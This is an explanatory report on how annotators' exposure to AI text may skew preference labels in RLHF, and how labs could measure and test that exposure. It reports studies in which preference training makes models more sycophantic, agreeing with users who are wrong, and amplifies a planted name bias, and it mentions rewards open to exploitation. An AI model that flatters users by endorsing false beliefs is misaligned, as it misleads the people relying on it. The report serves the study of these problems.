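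Labels that look noisy may still be skewed in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators who gave inconsistent answers in two datasets did so systematically. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Shifts can also cancel, since exposure might give some annotators a taste for bullet points and make others tired of them. If 30% of labels shift by five points one way and 30% by five points the other way, the average does not move. If the split is 40% and 20%, the average moves by one point, and the odds multiplier at a penalty of 0.1 is about 1.5. Training enlarges whatever shift remains, so cancellation protects the assistant only to the extent that the two sides balance.

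### How sycophancy grows in training

The closest parallel is sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed how annotators' tendency to favour agreement can train a model to agree with users who are wrong. They consider pairs of responses in which one endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. If the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing response are positive on average across these pairs, a reward model that fits the labels perfectly gives agreeing responses higher scores on average, and a small amount of training to increase those scores makes the assistant more sycophantic.

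Averaging logarithms gives strong preferences a lot of weight. If annotators choose the response that agrees with the user 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is negative, and a little training reduces sycophancy. Similarly, a mild preference for bullet points could have no effect on the model, or make it use fewer of them, if annotators strongly rejected them on a few prompts.

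The effect also depends on the starting model. Shapira and colleagues show that a habit grows little if the model already has it in almost every response. For example, an assistant that puts headings in nearly every answer can't use them much more often, even if its annotators come to like headings more.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as a tentative suggestion of the wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest score. As the number of responses per prompt grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored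 higher and fell on the others.

This is good evidence that selecting for high scores enlarges a reward model's lean in the expected direction. But the experiment began with finished reward models, so it did not trace a lean from a known group of annotators into a reward model. Shapira and colleagues support that step with theory and with earlier research that found annotators favoured responses matching a user's beliefs. There is no comparable evidence that exposure to AI creates a lean in preference labels.

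In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues trained a model on people's ratings, and its responses scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. These changes are modest, but the model had already been through Meta's own preference training. The ratings date from 2023, when few of the participants used language models daily, so heavy exposure is unlikely to explain their taste.

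### Real training falls short of the ideal

The figure of 3.3 assumes perfect optimisation. Shapira and colleagues also assume this, along with unlimited data, and acknowledge that real training could behave differently.

An experiment with an artificial bias suggests how large the difference might be. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) added signatures to chatbot responses and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour certain names. When two responses differed only in whether the name was a woman's or a man's, the annotators chose the woman's name by odds of about 2.6 to 1. They then trained a small language model on these labels with direct preference optimisation, which has the same ideal solution, at a penalty of 0.1. Training raised the probability the model gave to women's names from 50% to 96%.

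The formula predicts more than 99.99%. In log-odds, the model moved only about a third as far as predicted. If the same fraction applied to the sleep answers, the odds multiplier would be about 1.5 instead of 3.3, and the share of structured answers would be 60% instead of 77%. Nobody has tested whether the fraction is similar for smaller shifts. The objection reduces the estimate considerably, but the model in the experiment still acquired a very strong habit from a moderate bias.

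Ferrara and colleagues also planted a bias about names associated with Black or white Americans, and made a third of the annotators lean the other way on average. Their votes reduced the overall odds to about 2 to 1, but the trained model still gave the favoured names a probability of 99%.

The results with real annotators were less uniform. In MultiPref, a public dataset with labels from 227 people, annotators favoured both much longer responses and formatted responses by odds of 2.7 to 1. Training the small model on these labels made its answers about a third longer, but the share with formatting rose only from 58% to 62%, which was within the margin of error. A growing taste for headings and bullet points might therefore change an assistant less than an equal taste for length. The model had still learned some preference for formatting, since its implicit scores predicted annotators' choices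 better when only one of the two responses was formatted.

The annotators may have been right that many of the longer responses were better. Ferrara and colleagues prove that labels alone cannot settle this. Labels can show how annotators' leanings differ, but a leaning that all annotators share looks exactly like a real difference in quality. If every annotator had the same exposure to AI, a lab could not detect its effect by analysing their labels.

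### Other sources of reward

Human preference labels are also only one of several training signals, and some developers hardly need them. The small model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) went through reinforcement learning only on tasks that a program could check, so its developers trained no reward model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that ends with preference-based training and uses no new human annotation.

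Mixing in other signals dilutes a shift. If half of the preference labels in the earlier example came from an AI judge that chose each answer equally often, f would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the odds multiplier at a penalty of 0.1 would fall from 3.3 to 1.8.

A program can check whether code runs, but it can't judge whether advice about sleep should have bullet points. Developers still use preference training for such judgments, and it can have a large effect. In the Amazon recipe, preference training was the final stage, and it raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%. Chang and colleagues put this stage last partly because they consider its reward the one most open to exploitation. Because it comes last, no later training can weaken a taste the model acquires there.

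AI feedback might avoid the problem or introduce it from another source. Shapira and colleagues think their results support supervision by explicit rules or by models, which could avoid human biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that a model used as a judge can pass on its own style even when no human annotator is involved. A developer who reuses a reward model trained on other people's labels inherits those annotators' tastes.

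### The missing number

Nobody knows δ for exposure, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their values as illustrative, and the five points used here are invented. Studies of people's reactions to AI text don't give a value or even a consistent direction. If exposure made annotators five points less likely to choose the structured answer, the ideal assistant at a penalty of 0.1 would write it 23% of the time.

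The fraction f is also uncertain, because it depends on who counts as exposed. A lab that counted only daily users would get a much smaller f than one that counted everyone with some experience, and would need a different δ to match.

The formula can still give the largest shift a lab could ignore. Suppose the lab will accept a rise from 50% to 55% in how often its assistant writes structured answers. With f at 0.6 and a penalty of 0.1, δ must stay below about 0.8 points under ideal training, or about 2.5 points if real training moves the model only a third as far.

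## How can a vendor or lab measure an annotator's exposure to AI?

A short questionnaire and the vendor's count of how many AI responses each annotator has judged would together give a rough but usable measure of exposure. The count is incomplete, and questionnaire answers can be inaccurate because people are poor at estimating how much they use digital tools. Annotators who could lose their jobs for using AI during a task also have a reason to understate how much they use it elsewhere. Chat histories are more accurate, but many people don't share them when asked, and a vendor shouldn't make sharing them a condition of work.

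### Six parts of exposure

| Part of exposure | What to record | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Days of use, and messages per day | Chat history, or else a questionnaire |
| Recency | Use in the last two weeks, and any heavier period before that | Chat history, or else a questionnaire |
| Start | When weekly use began | Chat history, or else a questionnaire |
| Models | Chatbots used, and the one used most | Questionnaire |
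| Purpose | Writing, advice, coding, personal matters and so on | Questionnaire |
| Paid judging | AI responses read and judged for pay | Vendor's records, plus a question about other vendors |

Asking only how often annotators use AI would measure just part of their exposure. Suppose two annotators both use a chatbot every day. One started last month and asks it for synonyms, while the other has edited chatbot drafts for three years and rates responses for a second vendor in the evenings. Both would truthfully answer "every day", though the second has read far more AI text. Shi and colleagues' comparison of personal and non-personal conversations suggested that purpose can matter as much as amount.

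People also read AI text without choosing to, in search results, emails and product descriptions. An annotator often can't tell how much of it she sees, so a questionnaire can't measure this exposure well.

### What PRISM asked

PRISM is one of the few preference datasets that record participants' AI use. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 Prolific workers about their AI use in November and December 2023, before the workers rated any responses.

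| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI language models | Very 28.3%, somewhat 61.3%, not at all 10.4% |
| Direct use, for example through ChatGPT | Yes 77.5%, no 17.3%, unsure 5.3% |
| Indirect use, inside another product | Yes 73.6%, no 14.3%, unsure 12.1% |
| Frequency of use | Every day 7.3%, every week 21.1%, more than once a month 19.4%, once a month 24.9%, less than once a year 10.8%, not asked 16.5% |

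Workers who reported either kind of use could also tick any of 18 purposes or write in their own. Of these 1,253 people, 49.2% used AI for research, 37.4% for professional writing, 20.9% for casual conversation and 7.8% for relationship advice. A few wrote in answers such as "Doing Prolific tests", which may mean that they used AI to complete studies or only that they had taken part in studies about AI.

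The frequency question had no suitable answer for someone who used a chatbot every few months. Its top category, "every day", is also too broad now, because 32.2% of the 500 Prolific workers whom Sehgal and colleagues surveyed in September 2026 used ChatGPT at least daily. The questions also don't cover when people started using chatbots, which one they used most or how many responses they had rated for pay.

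The choice of question affects how much change a lab would notice. When Kirk and colleagues repeated three of the questions for *PRISM-X*, 76% of participants reported more frequent use but only 35.1% reported greater familiarity. A lab that asked only about familiarity would have missed at least half of the people whose use had grown.

### How accurate are people's answers?

Most of the research compares people's estimates of their phone or social media use with automatic records. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled many such comparisons in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* and concluded that self-reports are rarely accurate. Fewer than 10% of the estimates came within 5% of the logged time, according to *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*.

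People misjudge their screen time by different amounts and in different directions, so self-reports can rank them in the wrong order. The 319 students in *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* reported an average of 146 minutes of social media a day, while the logs showed 102. That error would do little harm in a study of exposure if everyone overestimated by the same proportion, because the heaviest users would still report the most. But in *Likes and impulsivity*, 71% of participants overestimated their screen time, 17% underestimated it and 12% picked the right range. The correlation between reported and actual time was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.44 among the adolescents in *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity*.

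If annotators' self-reported AI use has a correlation of 0.44 with their measured use, a lab that split them into heavier and lighter users by self-report would place about 65% in the correct half, compared with 50% by random assignment. At a correlation of 0.56, it would place about 69% correctly. These estimates assume that both measures roughly follow a bell curve.

Asking annotators about a recent period may make their answers more accurate. An app on the phones of the 495 adolescents in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* logged an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. Their estimates for the past year averaged 1.44 hours, but those they gave after the tracking averaged 1.63. Individual estimates can still be far off when the averages match, and the tracking itself may have made the adolescents more aware of their use.

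There is less evidence about AI use. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a study in which people's estimates of their use correlated moderately with their browsing records, which covered only web-based use. People may also overlook small uses. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% used it. About 21% used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday. These participants were saying how they would do a task rather than recalling how they had done it, but people who don't think of themselves as using AI for such things may well leave them out of an estimate.

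### Chat histories

A chat history gives dates and message counts without relying on the worker's memory. Sehgal and colleagues measured how intensively each worker used AI by dividing the number of prompts by the number of days between the first and last visible message. Europeans can request their ChatGPT histories under the right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) guided Prolific workers through such a request and collected the histories they donated.

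The record leaves out deleted conversations and covers only one account, so it misses separate work accounts and other chatbots. Most of Sehgal and colleagues' donors also used other chatbots.

People who donate their chat logs may also differ from those who don't. Of the 2,884 people who qualified for the study that collected the ChatGPT histories, 767, or 27%, completed it and donated. Sehgal and colleagues later asked these 767 for their Prolific records, and the 425 who agreed used ChatGPT about as much as the rest. This suggests that the second request did little to skew the sample by ChatGPT use, but the first request couldn't be checked the same way because nobody had logs for the people who refused to share them. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated chat logs had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than the other participants,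 so the researchers had to correct for these differences statistically.

A vendor can measure exposure without seeing an annotator's conversations. The annotator could run a small program on her own computer that counts active days and messages per month in her exported history and sends only those totals. If that seems too intrusive, the vendor could follow Voncken (2025), who compared survey answers with donated ChatGPT exports at group level, without linking individuals. This would show whether a questionnaire understates typical use, but not whose answers are wrong.

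A lab that runs its own chatbot already has logs of how people use it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked survey answers to users' internal ChatGPT identifiers and analysed their conversations with privacy-preserving methods. Doing the same with annotators would require their explicit agreement, because the lab would be looking into the private accounts of people who depend on it for income.

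### The vendor's own records

Vendors can measure an annotator's exposure to AI from paid judging almost exactly, at least on their own projects, because they know which tasks she completed and when. They should count the responses she read rather than the labels she produced. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise labels, so counting two responses per label would give 72 responses, eight times the true number.

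Paid annotation can itself expose annotators to many AI responses. Participants who went on to the rating stage of PRISM scored about 49 responses each, but a contractor who compares two responses every three minutes, 20 hours a week, reads about 20,000 in six months. For some annotators, this work could well be the main source of exposure to AI.

A vendor's count of the AI responses an annotator has seen misses work for other vendors. Prolific workers can download a list of their past submissions, with study titles and start and end times, but the list has no unique study identifiers, and it is rarely possible to tell from a title how many AI responses a study contained. A vendor therefore has to ask annotators about their exposure in work done elsewhere.

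A researcher with only the finished dataset can sometimes work out part of an annotator's exposure to AI responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose using the prompts in each annotator's recent work to estimate how much distressing material the annotator has seen, and time stamps to work out how long sessions lasted. If the dataset identifies annotators, a researcher could use the same approach to count the responses an annotator had judged earlier in the dataset.

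### Tests of recognising AI text

A vendor could also use a test, which might depend less on annotators' honesty than self-reports do. For example, it could show an annotator 20 short texts, each with an even chance of being AI-written, and ask which ones AI wrote. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

A recognition test measures a skill that people can lack even if they use AI often, although Russell and colleagues' frequent users had it. An annotator who wanted to hide her AI use could also fail on purpose. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes reliability, whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, whether it is correct. A recognition test could give the same score every week and still be a poor measure of exposure. The test would be more useful to a lab that wanted to know whether recognising AI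 style changes how people label.

### When honesty could cost a job

Contractors have lost their jobs for using AI during tasks, so annotators may worry that admitting to heavy use at home will attract suspicion. Reassuring them may not be enough to get honest answers. At the end of their survey, Xu and Malkin asked participants whether they had used AI to fill it in, and told them that the answer would not affect their pay. None of the Prolific participants said yes, although the researchers had flagged four of them for pasting text. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% said yes, though some of them may have been clicking at random.

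Workers can also have a reason to exaggerate their AI use. Prolific asks them about it, and researchers use the answers to recruit participants, as Sehgal and colleagues did in an earlier study to find ChatGPT users. A worker who reports using more tools may qualify for more studies. The answers are already on file, but this incentive makes them a weak measure of exposure.

A vendor could reduce both incentives by having an outside organisation run the questionnaire after annotators have been paid for a project. The organisation would give each annotator a random code and pass the answers to the lab's researchers under that code. The contract should bar anyone who assigns work, approves pay or investigates misconduct from seeing the answers. Collecting the answers without codes would protect annotators better, but then researchers couldn't connect annotators' exposure to their labels.

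Replacing names with codes isn't enough to keep people anonymous in a small group. Six questions with five options each allow 15,625 combinations of answers, so almost everyone in a group of 40 annotators could have a unique combination. The outside organisation should therefore pass on broad categories, such as light, medium and heavy use.

### Finding a group's rate without exposing individuals

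A lab studying exposure also needs to know how many annotators use AI during the task, which is the question annotators have most reason to answer falsely. Randomised response, which *Hidden Topics* (2026) traces to a 1965 paper by Warner, lets people answer without revealing their own behaviour. In one simple version, each annotator tosses a coin in private, then answers "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails.

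Suppose a vendor asks 1,000 annotators whether they broke the rules by using AI on a task in the past month, and 650 answer "yes". About 500 of them got heads and had to say so. The other 150 come from the roughly 500 who got tails, so the true rate is 150/500, or 30%. As a formula:

true share = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 1 = 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30

If 30% of the 1,000 annotators used AI, then 300 did, and all of them answered "yes". Another 350 answered "yes" without having used AI, so an annotator who answered "yes" has a 46% chance of having used it. This is higher than the 30% for the whole group, so annotators are only partly protected, but no manager could fairly dismiss someone for answering "yes".

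The coin makes the estimate less precise. The margin of error here is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 if everyone answered directly and honestly, so the vendor would need over four times as many annotators for the same precision. Sehgal and colleagues' list experiment was also less precise than asking directly. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 9.7% to 18.7%, while the direct question gave 8.7% to 14.3% with only a quarter as many respondents.

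The method also depends on people following the instructions. If 50 innocent annotators get heads but won't say "yes", the count drops to 600 and the estimate to 20%. List experiments have a similar weakness. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) shows that their estimates are biased when some respondents still misreport. Annotators must also trust that the coin toss is private. Those with monitoring software on their computers, as Katya had, should toss a physical coin, because a vendor could record an on-screen toss.

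Randomised response gives the lab a rate for a group, such as all heavy users, but doesn't identify which annotators used AI. A coded questionnaire is better for measuring exposure, because researchers need to connect each person's history to her labels.

### A model questionnaire

The following questions cover all six parts of exposure and should take about three minutes. Every question should allow "prefer not to say".

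1. On how many of the last 14 days did you use an AI chatbot or AI writing tool outside this project?
2. On a day when you use one, about how many messages do you send? Please check your chat history if you can. (1–5, 6–20, 21–50, more than 50)
3. In what month and year did you start using AI tools at least once a week?
4. Has there been a month or more when you used them much more than now? If so, when did it end?
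5. Which of these chatbots have you used in the last three months, and which one most? (List of names)
6. What do you mainly use them for? (Writing or editing, information and advice, coding, personal matters or company, other)
7. About how many AI responses have you rated or compared for pay in the last 12 months, on all platforms? (None, under 100, 100–999, 1,000–9,999, 10,000 or more)

Several of these adapt questions from earlier studies. The count of days follows *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), which asked separately about using AI to write messages to other people. *Safety Nudges* (2026) had participants look over their chat history before estimating their daily messages, and *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) had people pick the models they had used from a list. The second question uses wide ranges because *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across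 Computer Science Subfields* (2026) warns that heavy users may struggle to choose between close options, such as 3–5 and 6–10 prompts.

These questions are untested. To check them, a vendor could ask some annotators to answer them twice, a week apart, and compare volunteers' answers with totals from their chat histories. On long projects, the vendor should also repeat the questions every few months, because annotators' use of AI can change quickly.

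### What to store with each label

Most of today's public datasets can't be used to measure annotators' exposure to AI. *PRISM-X* (Kirk et al.) notes that widely used collections such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena lack stable user identifiers or detailed information about users. Without an identifier, nobody can tell whether a label was an annotator's first or ten-thousandth. PRISM links every rating to a coded profile that includes the participant's AI use, but only as of when they took the survey.

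Early RLHF projects collected some information about their annotators. Kirk and colleagues' 2024 comparison of five such projects covers characteristics such as gender, age, ethnicity and education, but not AI use, which is understandable because all five came out before ChatGPT. Only 19 of Ouyang and colleagues' 40 contractors gave demographic details, and a questionnaire about AI use could easily get a lower response rate. Harvey and colleagues point out that many papers don't describe their annotation process at all.

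It is harder to find out what records vendors keep privately. Published accounts of Mercor's projects mention contracts, monitoring software and checks on finished work, but don't mention any record of how much AI its contractors use in their own time.

At a minimum, a vendor should store the following with each label:

- a random code that stays the same for each annotator across projects
- the date and time
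- the model and version that wrote each response
- the version of the guidelines
- how many AI responses the annotator had already judged for this vendor
- any AI help that the labelling screen offered, and any AI use that the annotator disclosed

The last item covers AI use during the task, and keeping it in its own field prevents researchers from confusing it with exposure. Labels may shift when the guidelines or the model change, and without a record of both versions, a researcher could mistake that shift for an effect of growing exposure. The questionnaire answers belong in a separate file, linked to the labels only by the code, so that people who work with the labels every day don't need access to the answers.

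### Consent and monitoring

The GDPR requires organisations to say why they collect personal data and to collect no more than they need for that purpose. A count of active days is easier to justify than a full chat history, which may reveal health problems, family disputes and other people's names. The GDPR still applies when codes replace names if someone can match the codes to the people. Rules differ elsewhere, so a vendor with annotators in many countries may have to follow several sets.

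Consent is legally valid only if people are free to refuse, and a contractor who relies on the vendor or lab for income may not feel free to do so. Annotators who decline should have the same access to work as those who agree, and the managers who assign work shouldn't know who declined.

Willingness to share also depends on what people are sharing and with whom. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), 91.7% of 205 Swiss residents agreed to donate data from a chatbot to open-source AI development, compared with the 27% who shared their ChatGPT histories. Many didn't regard their anonymised questions as personal, but they still used the available settings to limit what researchers could use, for what purpose and for how long. A vendor could offer annotators similar choices.

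PRISM's consent form is a reasonable starting point. In it, Kirk and colleagues said they would publish the data under a numeric code, let participants skip demographic questions and give them 14 days to withdraw. They still warn that someone could identify participants from what they wrote. In their second consent form, Sehgal and colleagues said they might use a coded identifier to connect the answers to "prior research records", but didn't name the chat histories. A university ethics board approved this, but a vendor should name every source it intends to link, because its annotators have more to lose than volunteers in a study.

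Monitoring software can help a vendor detect AI use during tasks, but it records little about annotators' exposure to AI, most of which may happen outside paid hours. Extending the monitoring to their own time would mean watching them use AI in ways that break no rule.

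## How can annotator pools be compared by exposure?

A vendor can have heavy and light AI users judge the same response pairs and see whether they choose differently. Detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 130 annotators in each pool, which a large vendor could manage. Finding out whether AI use caused the difference is harder, because the two pools will differ in other ways. The vendor could test this most convincingly by randomly assigning some light users to use AI much more for a few months, then comparing their choices with those of light users who carried on as before.

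### The same pairs for both pools

In the basic design, heavy and light AI users judge the same response pairs on the same labelling screen, under the same instructions. Existing labels are a poor basis for comparison because vendors rarely give everyone the same work. If heavy users do more coding projects and light users do more creative writing, their labels will differ even if their tastes are identical. The annotators don't know which model wrote a response or that the study concerns AI use, since some might otherwise try to show that chatbots haven't changed them.

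Both pools also need the same answer options. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) compared how experts and a demographically diverse group judged the same images. The experts chose between "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure", while the other raters used a scale from 0 to 4, so the researchers had to compare the groups at several cut-off points. They also treated the experts' labels as correct, but a comparison by exposure shouldn't treat either pool's preferences that way.

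In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) randomly assigned 106 people in the United States to read or hear the same chatbot responses to 100 prompts. About nine people rated each response in each format. Raters in both groups tended to favour whichever response came second. A study of exposure should therefore show each pair in random order, so that this tendency doesn't favour one kind of response.

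For each prompt, the researchers subtracted one response's rating from the other's. The average difference was about the same for readers and listeners, yet the two groups chose the same winner on only 53% of prompts. Disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Some of the disagreement was related to length, since extra length raised readers' ratings more than listeners'. A comparison of heavy and light AI users should likewise test which features each pool favours.

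The 53% figure also needs a benchmark, because with nine ratings, two groups of readers would have disagreed on some prompts by chance too. In a study of exposure, researchers can split each pool into random halves and count how often the halves disagree. Disagreement between heavy and light users suggests a real difference only if it exceeds that level.

### A term for exposure in the Bradley–Terry model

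To test whether heavy users have a stronger taste for structured answers, researchers can add two terms to the gap between the responses' scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = q + b × F + c × E × F

Here q is how much better response A is than response B in ways that both pools value equally. F is 1 if only A is structured, −1 if only B is, and 0 if they have the same format. E is 1 for a heavy user and 0 for a light user. The coefficient b is light users' preference for structure, and c is heavy users' additional preference for it.

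Suppose the two answers about sleep are equally good, light users have no preference for structure, and c is 0.12. Light users then choose the structured answer 50% of the time and heavy users 53%. Heavy users' odds of choosing it are e^0.12, or about 1.13, times those of light users. The difference in percentage points depends on the starting point. If 80% of light users chose the structured answer, the same coefficient would mean that about 82% of heavy users did.

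The formula has no term for exposure alone because which response counts as A is arbitrary, so being a heavy user can't make someone favour A in general. Exposure can affect the choice only through a difference between the responses. The same is true of age, so adjusting for it requires a term for age times structure. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points to existing methods that allow for effects of the person judging.

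Shared pairs make c much easier to estimate than b. If most light users choose the structured answer, they may like structure or the answer may be better, and one pair isn't enough to separate b from q. But both pools see the same two answers, so q can't explain a difference between their choices if they value the answers' other qualities equally. Even then, c doesn't show whose taste is better. Heavy users may have learned that structured advice is easier to follow, or they may just be used to it.

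Researchers can replace F with the difference in length, in flattery or in the number of AI-typical words such as "crucial". Length and word counts are easy to measure, but flattery requires judgment. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had a language model score responses for sycophancy from 1 to 10. Its scores were very similar on a second run, though people should still check a sample.

These features often occur together, so their coefficients are hard to interpret. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models. A response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only feature in the statistical model. The figure fell to 19% when they added other formatting, and to 11% when they also added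 length and language. Similarly, if the only interaction term is exposure times bold text, heavy users' preference for long answers could appear as a preference for bold.

Putting all the features in one model helps, but it can't fully separate features that nearly always appear together. Editing the responses works better. A researcher could rewrite the structured answer about sleep as plain paragraphs with the same advice and almost the same length. If heavy users favour the structured version more than light users do, length and content can't be the reason. Edited pairs are less typical of real projects, so the study should also include some unedited ones.

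### Pairs on which the pools diverge

A single coefficient describes an average, so it can miss pairs on which heavy and light users react very differently. Test designers handle a similar problem by checking whether people of equal ability from two groups have the same chance of answering a question correctly. If not, the question shows differential item functioning, and the designers read it to look for a reason.

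*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) applied this check to a survey of physics concepts. Three questions showed moderate differences by race, but none was statistically significant. The study measured the differences in log-odds, the unit of score gaps in the Bradley–Terry model, so preference researchers could report their results the same way.

Preference pairs have no right answer, so researchers can't match annotators by ability. They could instead match on age, education and choices between answers that differ in accuracy or detail but not in style. Matching on choices between structured and plain answers would be a mistake. If exposure had strengthened heavy users' preference for structure on every pair, this matching would select light users with the same preference, and the difference between the groups would disappear.

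Suppose 80 annotators judge one pair, and researchers match them by whether they usually favour detailed or concise answers.

| Matched group | Heavy users choosing the structured answer | Light users choosing the structured answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usually favour detail | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Usually favour concision | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Heavy users' odds of choosing the structured answer are 2.7 times those of light users among people who favour detail, and 1.5 times among people who favour concision. The Mantel–Haenszel method, which takes a weighted average of such ratios, gives a combined ratio of 1.9, or about 0.66 in log-odds. With 80 people, a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

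Reliably detecting a difference between 50% and 70% on one pair requires about 90 annotators in each pool. Testing many pairs requires more annotators, because about one in 20 pairs will look significant by chance. For this comparison, all annotators should therefore judge the same small set of pairs.

People then need to read the pairs that stand out. Broukhim and colleagues did something similar and found that readers and listeners chose different winners on 68% of prompts that made sense only with the previous message, compared with 35% of the others. Researchers should test any pattern they find this way on new pairs, because it may be due to chance. Heavy and light users may also choose differently because they interpret "helpful" differently, rather than because their tastes differ. Harvey and colleagues list ambiguous instructions among the causes of annotation problems.

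### How many annotators are needed?

The study should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that matters to the lab. In the earlier training example, a lab could ignore a shift of up to about 2.5 points under realistic training, so a reasonable target is a three-point difference, with light users choosing the structured answer 50% of the time and heavy users 53%.

If every comparison were independent, the number needed in each pool would be:

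n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.03² ≈ 4,360

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting a real three-point difference, at 80%. Each 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally likely options, 0.5 × 0.5. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

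Comparisons by the same person aren't independent, since someone who likes bullet points will tend to choose them again and again. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of comparisons by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of comparisons per annotator and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two choices by the same person. A correlation of 0.02 means that annotators' rates of choosing the structured answer have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of annotators choose it between 43% and 57% of the time. With 100 comparisons each, even this small correlation gives a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or 2.98, and the study needs about 13,000 comparisons per pool.

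| Correlation within a person | Comparisons per annotator | Comparisons per pool | Annotators per pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,360 | 44 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 6,020 | 301 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 13,000 | 130 |
| 0.02 | 500 | 47,900 | 96 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 25,900 | 260 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 47,500 | 476 |

Extra labels from the same people soon add little. If the correlation between labels from the same annotator is 0.02, raising the number of comparisons per annotator from 100 to 500 reduces the number of annotators needed only from 130 to 96. The correlation for a taste like this is unknown, so a vendor should estimate it in a small pilot before choosing the sample size.

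Ignoring who made each label will make the results look more certain than they are. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tracked raters across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that their error margins don't account for people who voted more than once.

Annotators who share a workplace can also resemble one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to groups of 200 workers under shared conditions. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 workers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. If all the heavy users came from one vendor and all the light users from another, a difference between vendors could look like an effect of AI exposure. The study should therefore recruit both pools from the same vendors and projects.

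The number of pairs also matters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more items and more ratings per item both increase statistical power, and that the best balance between them depends on the measure. Spreading the comparisons over many pairs gives a better estimate of an average shift in taste. If the effect of exposure varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 10 points, this variation alone adds a standard error of 1 point with 100 pairs, which is a third of the difference the study is meant to detect. With 1,000 pairs, it adds only 0.3 points.

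These calculations assume that each annotator is in the right pool. If a split based on self-reported use puts 65% of annotators in the correct half, as estimated earlier, the measured difference will be 0.65 − 0.35, or 30%, of the true one. A true ten-point difference would look like three points. Comparing daily users with people who rarely use AI, and leaving out everyone in between, should reduce this problem.

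### How often people repeat a choice

People don't always choose the same response when they see a pair again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 78%. The annotators could also answer "about the same", so not every change was a reversal.

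The 68% might mean that annotators pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, since they would then make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The sample-size formula already includes this noise, because it treats each label as a choice that could go either way. But the noise also makes any change in taste look smaller in the labels. If 50% of light users and 55% of heavy users usually favour the structured answer, they will choose it in 50% and 53% of their labels, so a five-point gap in usual favourites becomes a three-point gap in the labels.

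Repeat noise matters even more in studies that follow people over time. If annotators judge the same pairs again after a year of heavy AI use and change 32% of their choices, they may be no less consistent than people who rejudge pairs after three days. Researchers therefore need to look for changes in one direction and include a group whose AI use stayed the same.

Every annotator should judge a few pairs again after several days, in reversed order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found annotators very consistent on this kind of check, but they were rating how similar two responses were, which may be easier to repeat than a preference. An exposure effect seems most likely to appear on close pairs, where choices are also least consistent.

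### Why heavy and light users may differ anyway

Heavy and light AI users differ in age, education, language and expertise, and any of these can affect which answers they prefer. Someone reading in a second language may find headings helpful and also have more reason to use a chatbot. A doctor may use AI every day at work, but her medical training may be why she prefers an answer about sleep that mentions medication.

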